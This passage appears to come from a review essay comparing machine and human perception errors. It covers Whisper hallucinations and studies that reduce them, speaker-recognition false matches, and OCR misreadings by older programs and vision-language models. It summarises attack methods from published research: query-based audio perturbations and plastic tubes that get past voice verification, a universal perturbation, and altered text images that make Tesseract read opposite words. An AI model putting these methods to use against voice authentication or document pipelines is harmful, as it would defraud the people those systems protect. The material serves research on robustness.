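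Models differ a great deal in how they handle repetition. Zolkepli made recordings that repeated a sound or word a known number of times. For one clip in twenty, Whisper large-v3-turbo, which has four decoder layers instead of 32, wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the recording contained. The full large-v3 had no such problem at that level. But turbo looped on only 17.2% of other recordings that had made large-v3 loop. Feather and colleagues' metamers were similarly specific to one network.

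Language habits influence ordinary transcription too, usually for the better, because they help a recogniser choose between words that sound alike. They can also override the speaker:

P(take | x) / P(pick | x) = [P(x | take) / P(x | pick)] × [P(take) / P(pick)]

Whisper transcribed "pick the bread and peanut butter" as "Take the bread and add butter", then invented the rest of a recipe. If the sound fits "pick" twice as well as "take", but "take" is five times as common at the start of such a sentence, the odds favour "take" by 2.5 to 1. One transcript can't prove that recipes in the training data caused the change, but replacing "peanut butter" with "add butter" makes the sentence read more like a cookbook.

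### Tests inside Whisper

If the hallucinated words come from the decoder's learned language patterns, changing the decoder should reduce them. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% on non-speech sounds after changing a small number of self-attention heads, the parts of the decoder that draw on the tokens already written. According to Aparin and colleagues' comparison, switching these heads off reduced large-v3's hallucination rate on city sounds from 96.0% to 24.1%. Retraining them reduced it to 15.5%, while the word error rate on clearly read audiobooks rose only from 2.11% to 2.19%. This is good evidence that the way the decoder uses its own text contributes to hallucinations.

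In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) compared the decoder's activity on noises that led Whisper to write text with its activity on noises that didn't. They found four directions in which the activity differed most and removed them from one decoder layer in large-v3. The hallucination rate on environmental sounds fell from 44.25% to 1.50%. The change raised the probability of the no-speech token, so Whisper's filter discarded more text. The change therefore affected the decision whether to write anything, which the simple language-model account leaves out. It also made Whisper reject 9.7% of a set of clear audiobook recordings. When the researchers applied the change only to sounds that Whisper had already flagged as possibly containing no speech, it rejected 1.9% of the audiobook recordings, and the hallucination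 rate on the environmental sounds was 8.38%.

Aparin and colleagues changed the encoder instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the 1,280 numbers describing each moment of sound as 10,240 features, of which only 50 are active at a time. A simple classifier learned which features distinguished noises that led to hallucinations from noises that Whisper rejected. The researchers then steered Whisper by shifting the ten most telling features in the opposite direction, in two encoder layers. Large-v3's hallucination rate on 26,963 test clips fell from 86.88% to 27.33%. (About 4% of those clips had labels for speech, music or human sounds, too few to affect the result much.)

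Aparin and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are not only a problem of the decoder, because the encoder's activity already reflects them. That activity had to differ between audio that causes hallucinations and audio that doesn't, since a decoder that always picks the most likely token gives the same output for the same input. The more interesting finding is that so few features were enough to change the outcome. The experiment can't show whether the encoder fails to encode that the audio is noise, or encodes it in a way that the decoder doesn't use correctly, because changing the decoder's input would help in either case.

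The steering also made transcription of real speech less accurate. Word error rate on clear English audiobooks rose from 2.11% to 3.70%, and character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings rose from 9.29% to 59.92%. Aparin and colleagues attribute the Chinese result partly to the autoencoder, which was probably not trained on Chinese. Steering can even lower the hallucination rate by breaking the model. When they steered the first layer of Whisper's small version, the hallucination rate fell to 0.89%, but the word error rate on clear speech was 124%.

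Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, tested whether the decoder's activity reveals hallucinations, using transcripts of real speech that people had checked. The signs were clearest in the middle layers, where a simple classifier scored a hallucinated transcript higher than one without hallucinations about 82% of the time. A more elaborate detector found two thirds of the hallucinations in the test recordings, but about four in ten of its warnings were false. The confidence scores that Whisper uses for its filter were much less useful, so they capture little of the decoder's information about whether the text has a basis in the sound.

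### Why published rates differ

| Study | Recordings | What counted as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Interviews | Several invented tokens that changed between runs | 1.4% |
| Jasiński and colleagues | Conference calls | Invented words marked by people | 23.8% |
| Barański and colleagues | Mixed sounds without speech | Any letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | Room noise | Any words | 61.9% |
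| Zolkepli | Room noise | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | City sounds | Text left after filtering | 76.1% |
| Aparin and colleagues | City sounds | Whisper's two scores failed to reject the clip | 96.0% |

All the rates except the first are for large-v3. Zolkepli writes that published rates for the same model and audio differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on whether researchers count any output or only words. But in Zolkepli's own results for OpenAI's models, this choice never doubles the rate, so other causes must matter too.

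The filter is one reason the rates differ. The last two rows of the table use the same collection of city sounds, and for the small version of Whisper the two studies differ even more, with rates of 12.3% and 67.1%. Aparin and colleagues counted a clip as rejected only if the no-speech probability was high and the decoder's confidence was low. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala describe discarding text whenever the no-speech probability was high, which would remove much more. The way Whisper searches for a transcript also affects the rate. When Barański and colleagues had it compare five candidate texts as it went along instead of following only one, hallucinations around speech rose from 19.5% to 28.2%.

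Larger Whisper models do not reliably hallucinate more or less often than smaller ones. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's tests, large-v3 hallucinated about five times as often as the medium model on city sounds, but half as often on another collection of sounds.

The choice of recordings probably makes the biggest difference. Zolkepli searched several collections for long loops and for words written where a speech detector found no speech. These errors appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube sounds, but in only 0.41% from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube and podcasts. GigaSpeech's makers had cut its recordings to the parts with speech, which removed most of the places where Whisper hallucinates.

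The same search found problems in 0.39% of clips from the conference calls that Jasiński and colleagues used, whereas they found problems in 23.8%. Their human annotators also marked single invented words, such as "was", which the search would miss. Zolkepli describes what appear to be the same annotated clips as recordings that had made a model fail. If they are the same clips, 23.8% is not the rate to expect in an ordinary call.

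### Newer recognisers on noise

Koenecke and colleagues thought in early 2024 that these hallucinations were specific to OpenAI. They found no similar hallucinations when they ran the 187 problem recordings through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. The comparison favoured Whisper's competitors, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed. They suggested that the other companies were not yet using generative language models the way OpenAI did.

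Several newer recognisers that use a large language model as their decoder also hallucinate. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of them on 1,000 clips of sounds such as wind and machine hum. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR and ByteDance's Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the clips without transcribable speech, and Fun-ASR did so for 29.3%. The paper gives no result for Whisper on the same clips, so these figures do not show that the newer systems are better. The test also used sounds chosen because they were likely to cause false transcripts, and some clips contained faint speech under heavy noise.

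Xu and colleagues at Alibaba report that their own system hallucinated on 4.5% of the clips, compared with 35.5% for a version of the same base model without their additions. They added a small network that predicts the pitch of a voice at each moment. The decoder gives the sound less weight where the prediction is poor, and it also receives a signal about the quality of the whole recording. The researchers mainly credit the signal about overall quality, but they tested the separate parts on whispered speech, not on noise, so it is unclear which part prevents hallucinations.

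### Teaching a recogniser to stay silent

The simplest remedy is to cut out everything but speech before Whisper receives the recording. Barański and colleagues did this with a separate program, which reduced the word error rate on speech with added noise from 104.8% to 8.0%. Removing loops and known hallucinated phrases from the finished text instead reduced it to 17.1%, and using both methods reduced it to 6.5%. The list of phrases leaves out "thank you", the most common hallucination, because people really do say it.

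Another approach is to train Whisper on noise paired with empty transcripts. Zolkepli tested a version of turbo that the Malaysian group Mesolitica had trained partly in this way. It wrote words for 9.3% of everyday non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original turbo. But when a voice said one of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, the retrained model transcribed it only 41.1% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the original. It also wrote nothing for 58% of the recordings with repeated speech. The training had made the model more likely to write nothing, whatever the recording contained, without making it much better at telling speech from noise.

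Zolkepli then trained large-v3 on noise together with synthetic voices saying the same phrases. Adding the spoken phrases reduced hallucinations on real recordings without voices in 31 of 33 comparisons, and improved recognition of the phrases in 32. One of the best models wrote words for 47.8% of those recordings, down from 99.9%, and recognised 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. But its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. The 99.9% starting rate is higher than in ordinary use because the recordings came from a search for failures.

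*Listen Like a Teacher* (Tripathi, Menon and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on speech in heavy noise and let the decoder use several layers of the encoder instead of only the last. When the noise had ten times the power of the speech, the small model's word error rate in English was 29.7%, compared with 39.6% after ordinary training on noisy speech. A score for how well the transcripts kept the meaning barely changed, from 0.876 to 0.877, so the improvement may have come mostly from fewer mishearings.

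### People who expect words, and classifiers that must answer

As with Whisper, people's expectations can make up for what a sound lacks. Listeners told that a song may be playing faintly sometimes report hearing it when there is only noise, and someone who knows the words of a hidden command makes them out more easily.

A person's expectations depend on the situation. Nobody who transcribes a medical interview expects the patient to thank viewers for watching, but Whisper may write those thanks over rain, traffic or an empty room. People can also leave a gap, as most listeners did when they heard one of Carlini and colleagues' computed commands between two spoken sentences, while Whisper often writes something even when there are no words. Listeners who report hearing a song in noise have usually been led to expect it, so they are a poor guide to what people write down unprompted.

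An image classifier such as AlexNet gives television static a label because it has no output for "nothing". Whisper can end the text immediately and also has a no-speech token, but it does not use these options often enough. An option to reject an input is of little use unless the model has learned when to use it, as with the extra category for fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues gave their network.

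The two errors also arise differently. A classifier gives one label, and people could often trace the labels of patterned images to a colour or shape. Whisper builds a sentence in which each word makes the next more likely, so a weak first guess can lead to a fluent statement that resembles nothing in the recording. Models that describe pictures in words are more like Whisper, because they also have decoders and sometimes mention objects that are not in the picture.

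## A stranger's voice accepted as a known speaker

Software that recognises speakers can accept a stranger as someone it knows, an error called a false match. This matters because some banks and phones use a voice as a password. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) explain in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice software, that speech and speaker recognisers prepare sound in much the same way, but a speaker recogniser stops once it has a score for each person it knows. It can't invent sentences as Whisper does, because those depend on a decoder and a speaker recogniser has none.

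### From a recording to a decision

Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) describes the usual steps. The customer first records some speech, and a network turns it into a vector, which is a list of numbers that should depend on the voice and not on the words. When someone later claims to be that customer, the system makes a second vector from the new recording, calculates how similar the two vectors are, and accepts the speaker if the score is above a threshold. A common score is cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of the vectors but not on their lengths:

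cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the system has stored (3, 4, 0) for Anna and the threshold is 0.7. Anna's next recording gives (4, 3, 0), so the score is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the system accepts her. A stranger's recording gives (0, 3, 4), which scores 12/25 = 0.48, and the system rejects it. If a change to the stranger's recording moves its vector to (2, 6, 3), the score rises to 30/35, or about 0.86, and the system accepts the stranger as Anna. The system compares only the vectors, so even a faint change can work if it moves the vector far enough.

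A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more genuine customers. Researchers often summarise both errors with the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of strangers accepted equals the share of genuine customers rejected.

Some systems instead identify a speaker by picking the best match from a list of known people. If such a system has no threshold, it always names someone. It would identify the stranger's unaltered voice as Anna's if nobody else on the list scored above 0.48.

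### How well people match voices

People also mistake one voice for another, so a false match is not necessarily an error that only a machine would make. Afshan, Kreiman and Alwan (2020), in *Speaker discrimination in humans and machines*, asked 30 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. For read speech, listeners who were native speakers of American English had an equal error rate of 6.96%, compared with 14.35% for an automatic system. When one recording was read aloud and the other came from a conversation, these listeners and the system did not differ significantly. Combining the listeners' answers with the system's worked better than using either alone, which suggests that people and machines make partly different errors.

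In most other comparisons, automatic systems do better than untrained listeners. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier studies and finds few exceptions, some of which involved older technology or short recordings. Listeners also differ greatly from one another. In one study that used deliberately difficult pairs of voices, individual error rates ranged from 34% to 56%. One listener accepted 10% of the different-speaker pairs as the same person, and another accepted 97%.

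Knowing a voice helps people recognise it when it changes, such as between chatting and shouting. In *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information* (Lavan, Kreitewolf and colleagues, 2021), listeners heard clips of two characters from the television series *Breaking Bad*. They were more likely to hear two clips as one person when the clips had similar frequency spectra, whether or not they had seen the series. People therefore also rely on a kind of acoustic similarity, though not necessarily the kind a network calculates.

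People and machines make some of the same errors. In *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers*, participants who knew the celebrities' voices were worse at telling a celebrity from an impersonator than from an obviously different speaker. *Speech After Gender* (2024) describes the opposite error, in which both automatic systems and untrained listeners fail to recognise one person who has changed her voice. It attributes this to a shared assumption that the texture of a voice is fixed. Only six untrained listeners took part.

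A false match is alien, then, only if listeners who hear both voices can plainly tell that they belong to different people.

### A small change to the recording

In *Who is Real Bob?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) altered strangers' recordings so that speaker recognisers would accept them as a particular person. They did not know the systems' parameters, so they added small random noises to a recording, had the system score each version, and used the scores to decide how to change the recording next. They estimated the hidden acceptance threshold by gradually raising a rejected recording's score until the system accepted it.

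Two verification systems built with Kaldi, which calculate their scores with statistical models instead of cosine similarity, each accepted 99% of the altered recordings as the chosen person. The perturbations were about 31 dB quieter than the speech, or less than 3% of its amplitude.

These two systems were not very strict, since they accepted 10% to 11% of unaltered recordings by strangers. But the attack also succeeded every time against a commercial system from the Chinese company Talentedsoft, which accepted only 0.15% of such recordings. These attacks took about 2,500 queries on average, which a bank might notice.

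The attack also worked when the stranger and the known speaker were of different sexes. One Kaldi system accepted all of these altered recordings, and the other accepted 98%. These attacks took more steps than those between speakers of the same sex, averaging 135 rather than 31 on the first system.

When the altered recordings were played through a loudspeaker a metre from a phone, one system accepted them as the chosen person 76% of the time and the other did so every time. But these perturbations were much louder, with at least about a third of the speech's amplitude. Chen and colleagues also sent 200 altered recordings, made on one of their own systems, to Microsoft's verification service. The service returned a noise error for 190 and accepted one of the other ten. They report this as a 10% success rate, but it is 0.5% of all the recordings they sent.

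### Speaking through a tube

In *Tubes Among Us*, Ahmed, Wani and colleagues (2022) got false matches by having attackers speak into plastic pipes from a hardware store, without altering any recordings.

In ordinary speech, the vocal folds produce a buzz, and the throat and mouth strengthen some of its frequencies and weaken others. This filtering depends on the shape of a person's vocal tract, so it helps to identify the speaker. A tube in front of the mouth adds a second filter. An open tube of length L and diameter d strengthens sound most at the frequency

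f₀ = c / (2(L + 0.8d))

and at its multiples, where c is the speed of sound. For a tube 1.54 metres long and 5.2 centimetres wide, f₀ is about 110 Hz, which lies within the usual pitch range of a man's voice. Ahmed and colleagues found that tubes also change the pitch that software estimates from a recording, and that the tubes' dimensions explain about 55% of the variation in this change.

The researchers simulated tubes on a computer and searched for dimensions that would make a system identify the speaker as a chosen person. An attacker needs the system's scores to do this, but no recording of the victim. By speaking through one or two tubes, a person could pass as an average of 500 of the 7,205 people one system could identify, and 137 of the 250 another could, so an attacker can't impersonate just anyone. The method worked better when the attacker and the victim were of the same sex.

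Fourteen people then read 50 sentences through each of three real tubes. On average, 61.61% of the false matches predicted by the simulation also occurred with live speech, and individual averages ranged from 35% to 78%. This rate covers only cases in which the simulation had already succeeded, so it is not the chance that a person speaking through a tube will pass as somebody else. Twelve of the participants also tried to imitate celebrities without a tube, after studying videos of them, and succeeded in 14 of 225 attempts (6.2%).

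Both systems picked the closest person from a list and had no threshold. The average cosine similarity between the tube recordings and the victim's voice was between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the tube, compared with 0.07 or 0.08 for other people. The victim was clearly the closest match, but a verification system with a strict threshold might have rejected the recordings. Ahmed and colleagues found that the system was less confident about tube recordings than about normal ones, and suggested training it to reject uncertain cases.

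Software that checks for a live speaker offered little protection. When set to accept all normal live speech, the best of five detectors also accepted about 77% of the tube recordings. In one sense this was correct, because a live person was speaking.

### What listeners heard

Both teams played pairs of recordings to people online and asked whether each pair came from the same speaker. Chen and colleagues had 161 valid questionnaires, and Ahmed and colleagues recruited 151 listeners.

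| Pair of recordings | Chen and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, both normal | 53.7% "same" | 44% "same" |
| Different people, both normal | 86.5% "different" | 89% "different" |
| Attack recording and the real speaker | 54.6% "same" | Not tested |
| Attack recording and the impersonated person | Not tested | 16% "same" |

Listeners in both tests often failed to recognise that two normal recordings came from the same person. The 54.6% for Chen and colleagues' altered recordings, though low, is therefore no worse than the result for normal ones. This suggests that the perturbations did not make the speaker sound like someone else.

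That average combines quiet and loud perturbations, which listeners judged differently. They answered "same" for 64.9% of the pairs with a quiet perturbation and "different" for 54.0% of those with one loud enough to work through a loudspeaker. Chen and colleagues write that six of the nine altered pairs were loud and three were quiet, but then the "same" and "different" answers for the loud pairs would add up to more than 100%. The figures fit if three pairs were loud and six were quiet, in which case only about a third of the answers for the loud pairs were "same". Listeners also heard noise in 84.8% of the loud recordings, compared with 20.2% of the quiet ones and 10.7% of the originals.

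Chen and colleagues did not ask whether an altered recording sounded like the person the system took it for. The attacks in which the speaker and the target were of different sexes provide some indirect evidence. As an attention check, the survey included three pairs of one male and one female voice, and 161 of 172 participants judged all three correctly. If a faint perturbation leaves a man's voice sounding like a man's, few people would confuse it with a particular woman's. These false matches are the clearest examples in speaker recognition of errors that people would not make.

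The evidence for the tubes is weaker, although Ahmed and colleagues did play the victim's voice to listeners. Listeners called the attacker and the victim the same person 16% of the time and were unsure another 12%. For two normal recordings of different people, up to 11% of answers were "same" or unsure, so the tube may have made the voices only slightly more alike to people. However, 63% of the tube recordings sounded unnatural, and a listener might answer "different" because one recording sounds hollow and the other doesn't. A fairer test would play both voices through a tube.

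Face recognition has similar problems. Researchers test people on unfamiliar faces much as they do on voices, by asking whether two samples show the same person, as in *Familiarity Is Key*. Attackers have fooled face recognisers with specially made glasses and hats. Ahmed and colleagues point out that these objects carry a pattern that a computer designed as a digital image, whereas a tube changes the voice through ordinary acoustics.

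### Words and voices in the same sound

Chen and colleagues explain that a speech recogniser should ignore who is speaking, while a speaker recogniser should ignore the words. Ahmed and colleagues found that the same attacker could pass as different people depending on the sentence spoken. They attribute this partly to speaker recognisers not fully separating a voice from what it says.

Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DUAP*, looked for a single sound that, when added to any recording, would make at least half of the characters in its transcript wrong and make a speaker recogniser name one chosen person out of 81. The added sound caused that error rate in every transcript by Whisper's small version and in between 60% and 84% of those by three commercial services. All six speaker recognisers named the chosen person at least 99.9% of the time.

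Sun and colleagues argue that the two tasks rely on largely separate features of the sound. They calculated the direction in which to change the perturbation to affect each task, and found that the two directions were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always almost at right angles. For one second of sound with 16,000 samples, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically within 0.01 of zero. Comparing the directions for two speech recognisers would show whether directions for the same task are any more alike.

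Their other evidence is that perturbations designed for one task mostly failed at the other. But those designed for speaker recognition were far quieter, so they may have been too faint to spoil a transcript. Those designed for speech recognition counted as successful only if the system named one particular person, so they could have changed the apparent speaker and still been counted as failures. When Sun and colleagues removed the speaker objective from their method, the systems still named the chosen person 25.9% of the time, compared with about 1.2% expected from guessing. The two tasks may therefore overlap, or the noise may have accidentally made many recordings resemble the same person.

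The final perturbation was loud, which makes the results harder to interpret. Its signal-to-noise ratio was −6.96 dB, so the added sound had about five times the power of the speech. When the same noise dominates every recording, a speaker recogniser that has to choose from a list may be responding mostly to the noise. Sun and colleagues call the perturbation imperceptible, but they tested this with software that predicts listeners' ratings of the sound, which averaged 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not ask listeners whether they could still recognise the speaker or understand the words.

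## Printed words read as other words

Software that reads a printed page takes in an image, as AlexNet does, and writes text, as Whisper does. It may misidentify the shapes on the page, or it may write words that fit the sentence but are not on the page. Older systems mainly make the first kind of mistake. Newer ones, which use a language model to write the text, make both.

### Digits that a scanner replaced

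A scanner can change the numbers on a page even when it is only supposed to store a picture of it. David Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes a construction plan scanned on a Xerox machine in July 2013 with text recognition off. In the scan, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. In a table of costs, 65 had become 85, an error noticed only because the amounts should have been in ascending order.

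The machine saved its pictures in a format called JBIG2, which can make files smaller by storing repeated shapes only once. The software cuts the page into small patches, groups the ones that look alike, and keeps one patch from each group. When someone opens the file, that patch appears in place of every patch in its group. If the software groups a 6 with an 8, the page can show an 8 in both places.

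On a pocket calculator, for example, digits are made of up to seven bars, and a 6 differs from an 8 by only one. A program that ignores a one-bar difference, to allow for dirt or uneven ink, will treat the two digits as the same. A lossless version of the method also saves the difference between each patch and the stored one, so that the original digit can be restored. Xerox seems to have left this step out.

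Many kinds of compression blur small print when they discard detail, so people can see that the print may be unreliable. The false 8 was sharp because it was a copy of a real 8 from elsewhere on the page, including the dent in its left side. A typist who misread a 6 would also type a clear 8, but people know that typists make mistakes, and they expect a scan to be a photograph of the page.

Xerox at first said that its default settings were safe. A correction in HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* reported the company's statement that the error occurred only if users changed two settings. Kriesel then reproduced the error with the compression setting Xerox had recommended and a higher resolution. Xerox confirmed that the bug was eight years old and could affect every compression setting, and had to prepare a patch for hundreds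 of thousands of machines.

This is excessive invariance, since the software treated two digits as the same even though people can tell them apart. An overly loose rule for similarity was enough to cause the error, without a neural network. People can partly understand the error, because a 6 looks like an 8.

### Print altered to read as its opposite

In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) slightly altered images of printed words so that people would still read the original words but Tesseract, a popular open-source OCR program, would output words with the opposite meaning. Tesseract uses CTC, as DeepSpeech does. Song and Shmatikov knew all of Tesseract's parameters and searched for the changes much as Carlini and Wagner did with speech at about the same time.

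They picked 120 pairs of opposites with similar spellings, such as "presence" and "absence", and rendered the words in four typefaces, each in plain, bold, italic and bold italic. Tesseract read at least 96% of the unaltered words correctly in every typeface. It output the opposite word for about 93% of the altered images on average, from 79% in plain Courier to 97% in bold Arial. The changes were small. A typical change to a word was equivalent to turning about two pixels from black to white, though it was spread over many pixels.

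The method also worked on whole documents. In an email stating that President Obama would "substantially increase" American forces in Afghanistan, Tesseract read "increase" as "decrease". In another email, it changed the date of a dinner from Tuesday, May 19 to Thursday, May 21 and the sender's name from Terry to Jerry.

Song and Shmatikov did not test human readers, but the altered words they show are still easy to read. The errors are less strange than those Carlini and Wagner caused in speech recognition, where the transcribed sentence could be entirely unlike the original. Tesseract could only be made to misread a word as one that looked somewhat similar. People can see the likeness between "hire" and "fire", for example, but would not confuse them in clear print.

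These errors can affect any program that analyses the text afterwards. Song and Shmatikov took two collections of film reviews and worked out which words to replace so that a classifier would mistake praise for criticism or the reverse. They then altered images of 250 reviews from each collection to make Tesseract output the replacements. The classifiers had classified all the original reviews correctly, but with Tesseract's text they got only 5% right in one collection and none in the other. In a similar test with news articles, 86.3% of the texts were assigned to a topic the researchers had chosen.

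Song and Shmatikov used only texts for which the replacements had already fooled the classifier when typed in directly, so these figures show that the images could deliver those replacements, not that the attack would work on nearly every review. Reversing the classifier's verdict with high confidence required changing about 30% of the words in one collection, but only 1% to 2% in the other. Some of the resulting text was nonsense, such as "too mess too the Swashbucklers" for "the best of the Swashbucklers", which a person would notice but the classifier did not detect.

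An altered word that Tesseract misread in one document could not simply be pasted into another, because Tesseract's reading of a word depends on the rest of the line. The altered images did not cause errors in other OCR programs. One of these, OCRopus, turns every pixel fully black or white before it reads the page, which removes almost all of a faint grey perturbation. Song and Shmatikov got Tesseract to misread "superiority" as "inferiority" after printing and scanning the word, but the image had to be visibly noisier. Tesseract often rejects noisy images, whereas speech recognisers have to work in noisy places.

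Text recognition systems that work in pure black and white can also be fooled. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, a 2020 paper, describes an attack on 100 black-and-white images of four-letter words that Tesseract had read correctly. It reports that changing one pixel made Tesseract output a different English word for about half of them. The attack searched for the most harmful pixel, so a random speck of dust would be much less likely to have this effect.

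### Words that are not on the page

Many recent text-recognition systems are vision-language models, which are language models that also take in images. Like Whisper, they generate text with a decoder, which helps them read faded print but can also make them invent words.

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, compared 17 text-recognition programs on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, most of them typewritten and many badly damaged by microfilming. They measured the character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra characters. On the median page, the rate was 1.72% for the best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, and 5.74% for DocTR, the best of the older programs. But Qwen's average over all pages was 11.17%, slightly worse than DocTR's 10.23%, because it occasionally failed badly.

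A low error rate can also hide serious changes. Some models added names to lists of people, even when the print was clear, or replaced one person or country with another. In an example from Gardella and colleagues, most of the models shown wrote plausible words for a patch too damaged to read, despite an instruction to mark unreadable text and invent nothing. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from what the models had learned about language and not from faint marks in the image.

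These invented names and words are the clearest examples of machine reading errors that people would not make, because people can find nothing on the page that resembles them. Gardella and colleagues give examples but do not count how often these errors occur, and they did not test human readers. An error rate cannot show how often they occur, because a wrong letter in "the" counts the same as a wrong letter in a victim's name.

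*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 400 questions about cards, receipts and invoices with blurred or hidden characters. The models had to give the readable characters and leave out the rest. Out of 100, GPT-4o scored 30.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0, while the paper's own smaller model, trained for the task, scored 58.1. These scores measure how closely the answers matched the expected text, not how often a model invented text. GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters than on unclear ones (22.8 against 36.1), so part of its low score may come from not answering in the expected form.

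The test also requires leaving out letters that can't be seen, which people seldom do when they read. In one of He and colleagues' examples, something covers the "ti" in "Beautiful", and the test's correct answer leaves a gap there. Nearly anyone would guess the missing letters correctly. Guessing is dangerous with an identity number, because the hidden digits can't be worked out from the visible ones.

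### When the print and the context disagree

The Uruguayan pages contain the misspelling "avejas", for "abejas" (bees). Qwen 3.6 silently corrected it in one mode, but left another misspelling, "permamentes", as it was. The calculation used for Whisper's "take" and "pick" also shows when a reader should correct such a word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second letter has faded and its remaining marks fit a "v" 20 times as well as a "b". Suppose also that "abejas" is 1,000 times as common as "avejas" in the text from which the model learned. If x is the image, then

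P(abejas | x) / P(avejas | x) = [P(x | abejas) / P(x | avejas)] × [P(abejas) / P(avejas)] = (1/20) × 1,000 = 50

The odds are 50 to 1 that the word is "abejas", although the marks on the page favour "avejas". If the letter were sharp and fitted a "v" 100,000 times as well as a "b", the same calculation would give odds of 100 to 1 for "avejas". A preference for common words should therefore have little effect on clear print. A model that corrects a clearly printed misspelling either gives that preference too much weight or gets too little detail from the image.

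The figure of 1,000 is also misleading here because it describes how often people in general write each spelling, while the reader has to work out what this typist wrote. Someone who has misspelt several other words on the page is more likely than most to have typed "avejas". A careful human transcriber can take this into account, or copy the misspelling and mark it as doubtful.

A model may silently correct a misspelling without noticing the mistake. In *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, Liang and Zhang (2025) asked models to find and correct real misspellings in images. The models did much worse than people, especially at correcting them.

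### Pages of misspellings and random letters

In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model, relies on context by altering words in 112 pages of English rendered as clean images. When they scrambled the letters in some words, the model read "ayreadl" as "already" and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". When they replaced "Speaker" with "Squeaker", it wrote "Square". Someone skimming the page might also read "ayreadl" as "already", but "expected" is harder to explain from the letters.

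Liang and colleagues then replaced all the words with random letters. DeepSeek-OCR can represent a page with more or fewer image tokens, the units its language model receives the picture in. The table gives its results at three settings.

| Reader | Precision on ordinary text | Precision on random letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, fewest image tokens | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, more image tokens | 95.2% | 42.1% |
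| DeepSeek-OCR, most image tokens | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| MonkeyOCR 3B | 97.4% | 80.0% |
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4% | 89.5% |

PaddleOCR-v5 was the only one of these with a traditional design, which finds the text and then recognises it in a separate step. On ordinary text it was less accurate than every other reader in the table except DeepSeek-OCR with the fewest image tokens, but it was the most accurate on random letters. DeepSeek-OCR relied less on context when it received more detail from the image, which also fits the calculation for "avejas".

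Liang and colleagues conclude that traditional OCR systems are much more robust than vision-language models, but they base this on only one working traditional system. The other, MinerU, scored below 10% even on ordinary text because it treated each page as one block. MonkeyOCR lost far less accuracy than the other vision-language models, so these models do not all depend on context to the same degree. Liang and colleagues did not ask people to copy the same pages.

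Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found a similar gap in Ancient Greek and Arabic. They rearranged the letters within words in clean images and compared five vision-language models with two traditional text-recognition programs, Tesseract and Kraken. The models' median character error rates rose by 13 to 42 percentage points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic, while the traditional programs' rates rose by no more than about 6. Changing the order of whole words had little effect on any of them. The models therefore seem to depend more on familiar words than on sensible sentences.

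Karamolegkou and colleagues warn that the models may simply find unfamiliar sequences of letters harder to recognise, rather than "repairing" the text. To separate the two explanations, they compared how probable each token in a Greek transcript was with and without the image. When olmOCR-2 replaced a word with another real word, its choice depended less on the image than its ordinary misreadings did, as expected of a guess from context. With Qwen3-VL-8B, such replacements depended more on the image, so two models can make equally fluent errors for different reasons.

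This may be why no single remedy worked. One method that makes a model rely more on the image reduced the errors of both Qwen3-VL models in Greek but increased them in Arabic. Another reduced their errors in Arabic but had no clear effect in Greek. On real scans, a Kraken model trained on similar books matched the best vision-language model in Greek, with a median error rate of 4.1%, and was much better in Arabic, at 3.1% against 10.5%.

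### Print that people read and models do not

Most direct comparisons between people and machines use unusual print rather than damaged documents. The experiments in *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) used Chinese characters with disrupted shapes and English words printed over one another. People could still read both, but the vision-language models tested failed.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) describes 300 images that each contain two pieces of text, one formed by outlines and the other by shading. Ten people took part, with two viewing each image, and they read both texts completely in 96.0% of cases, whereas vision-language models read only one of the two. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 pixels on each side, people could still read 98.7% of the shaded texts but none of the outlined ones. A model that loses fine detail early on might miss the outlined text for the same reason,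 regardless of its language habits.

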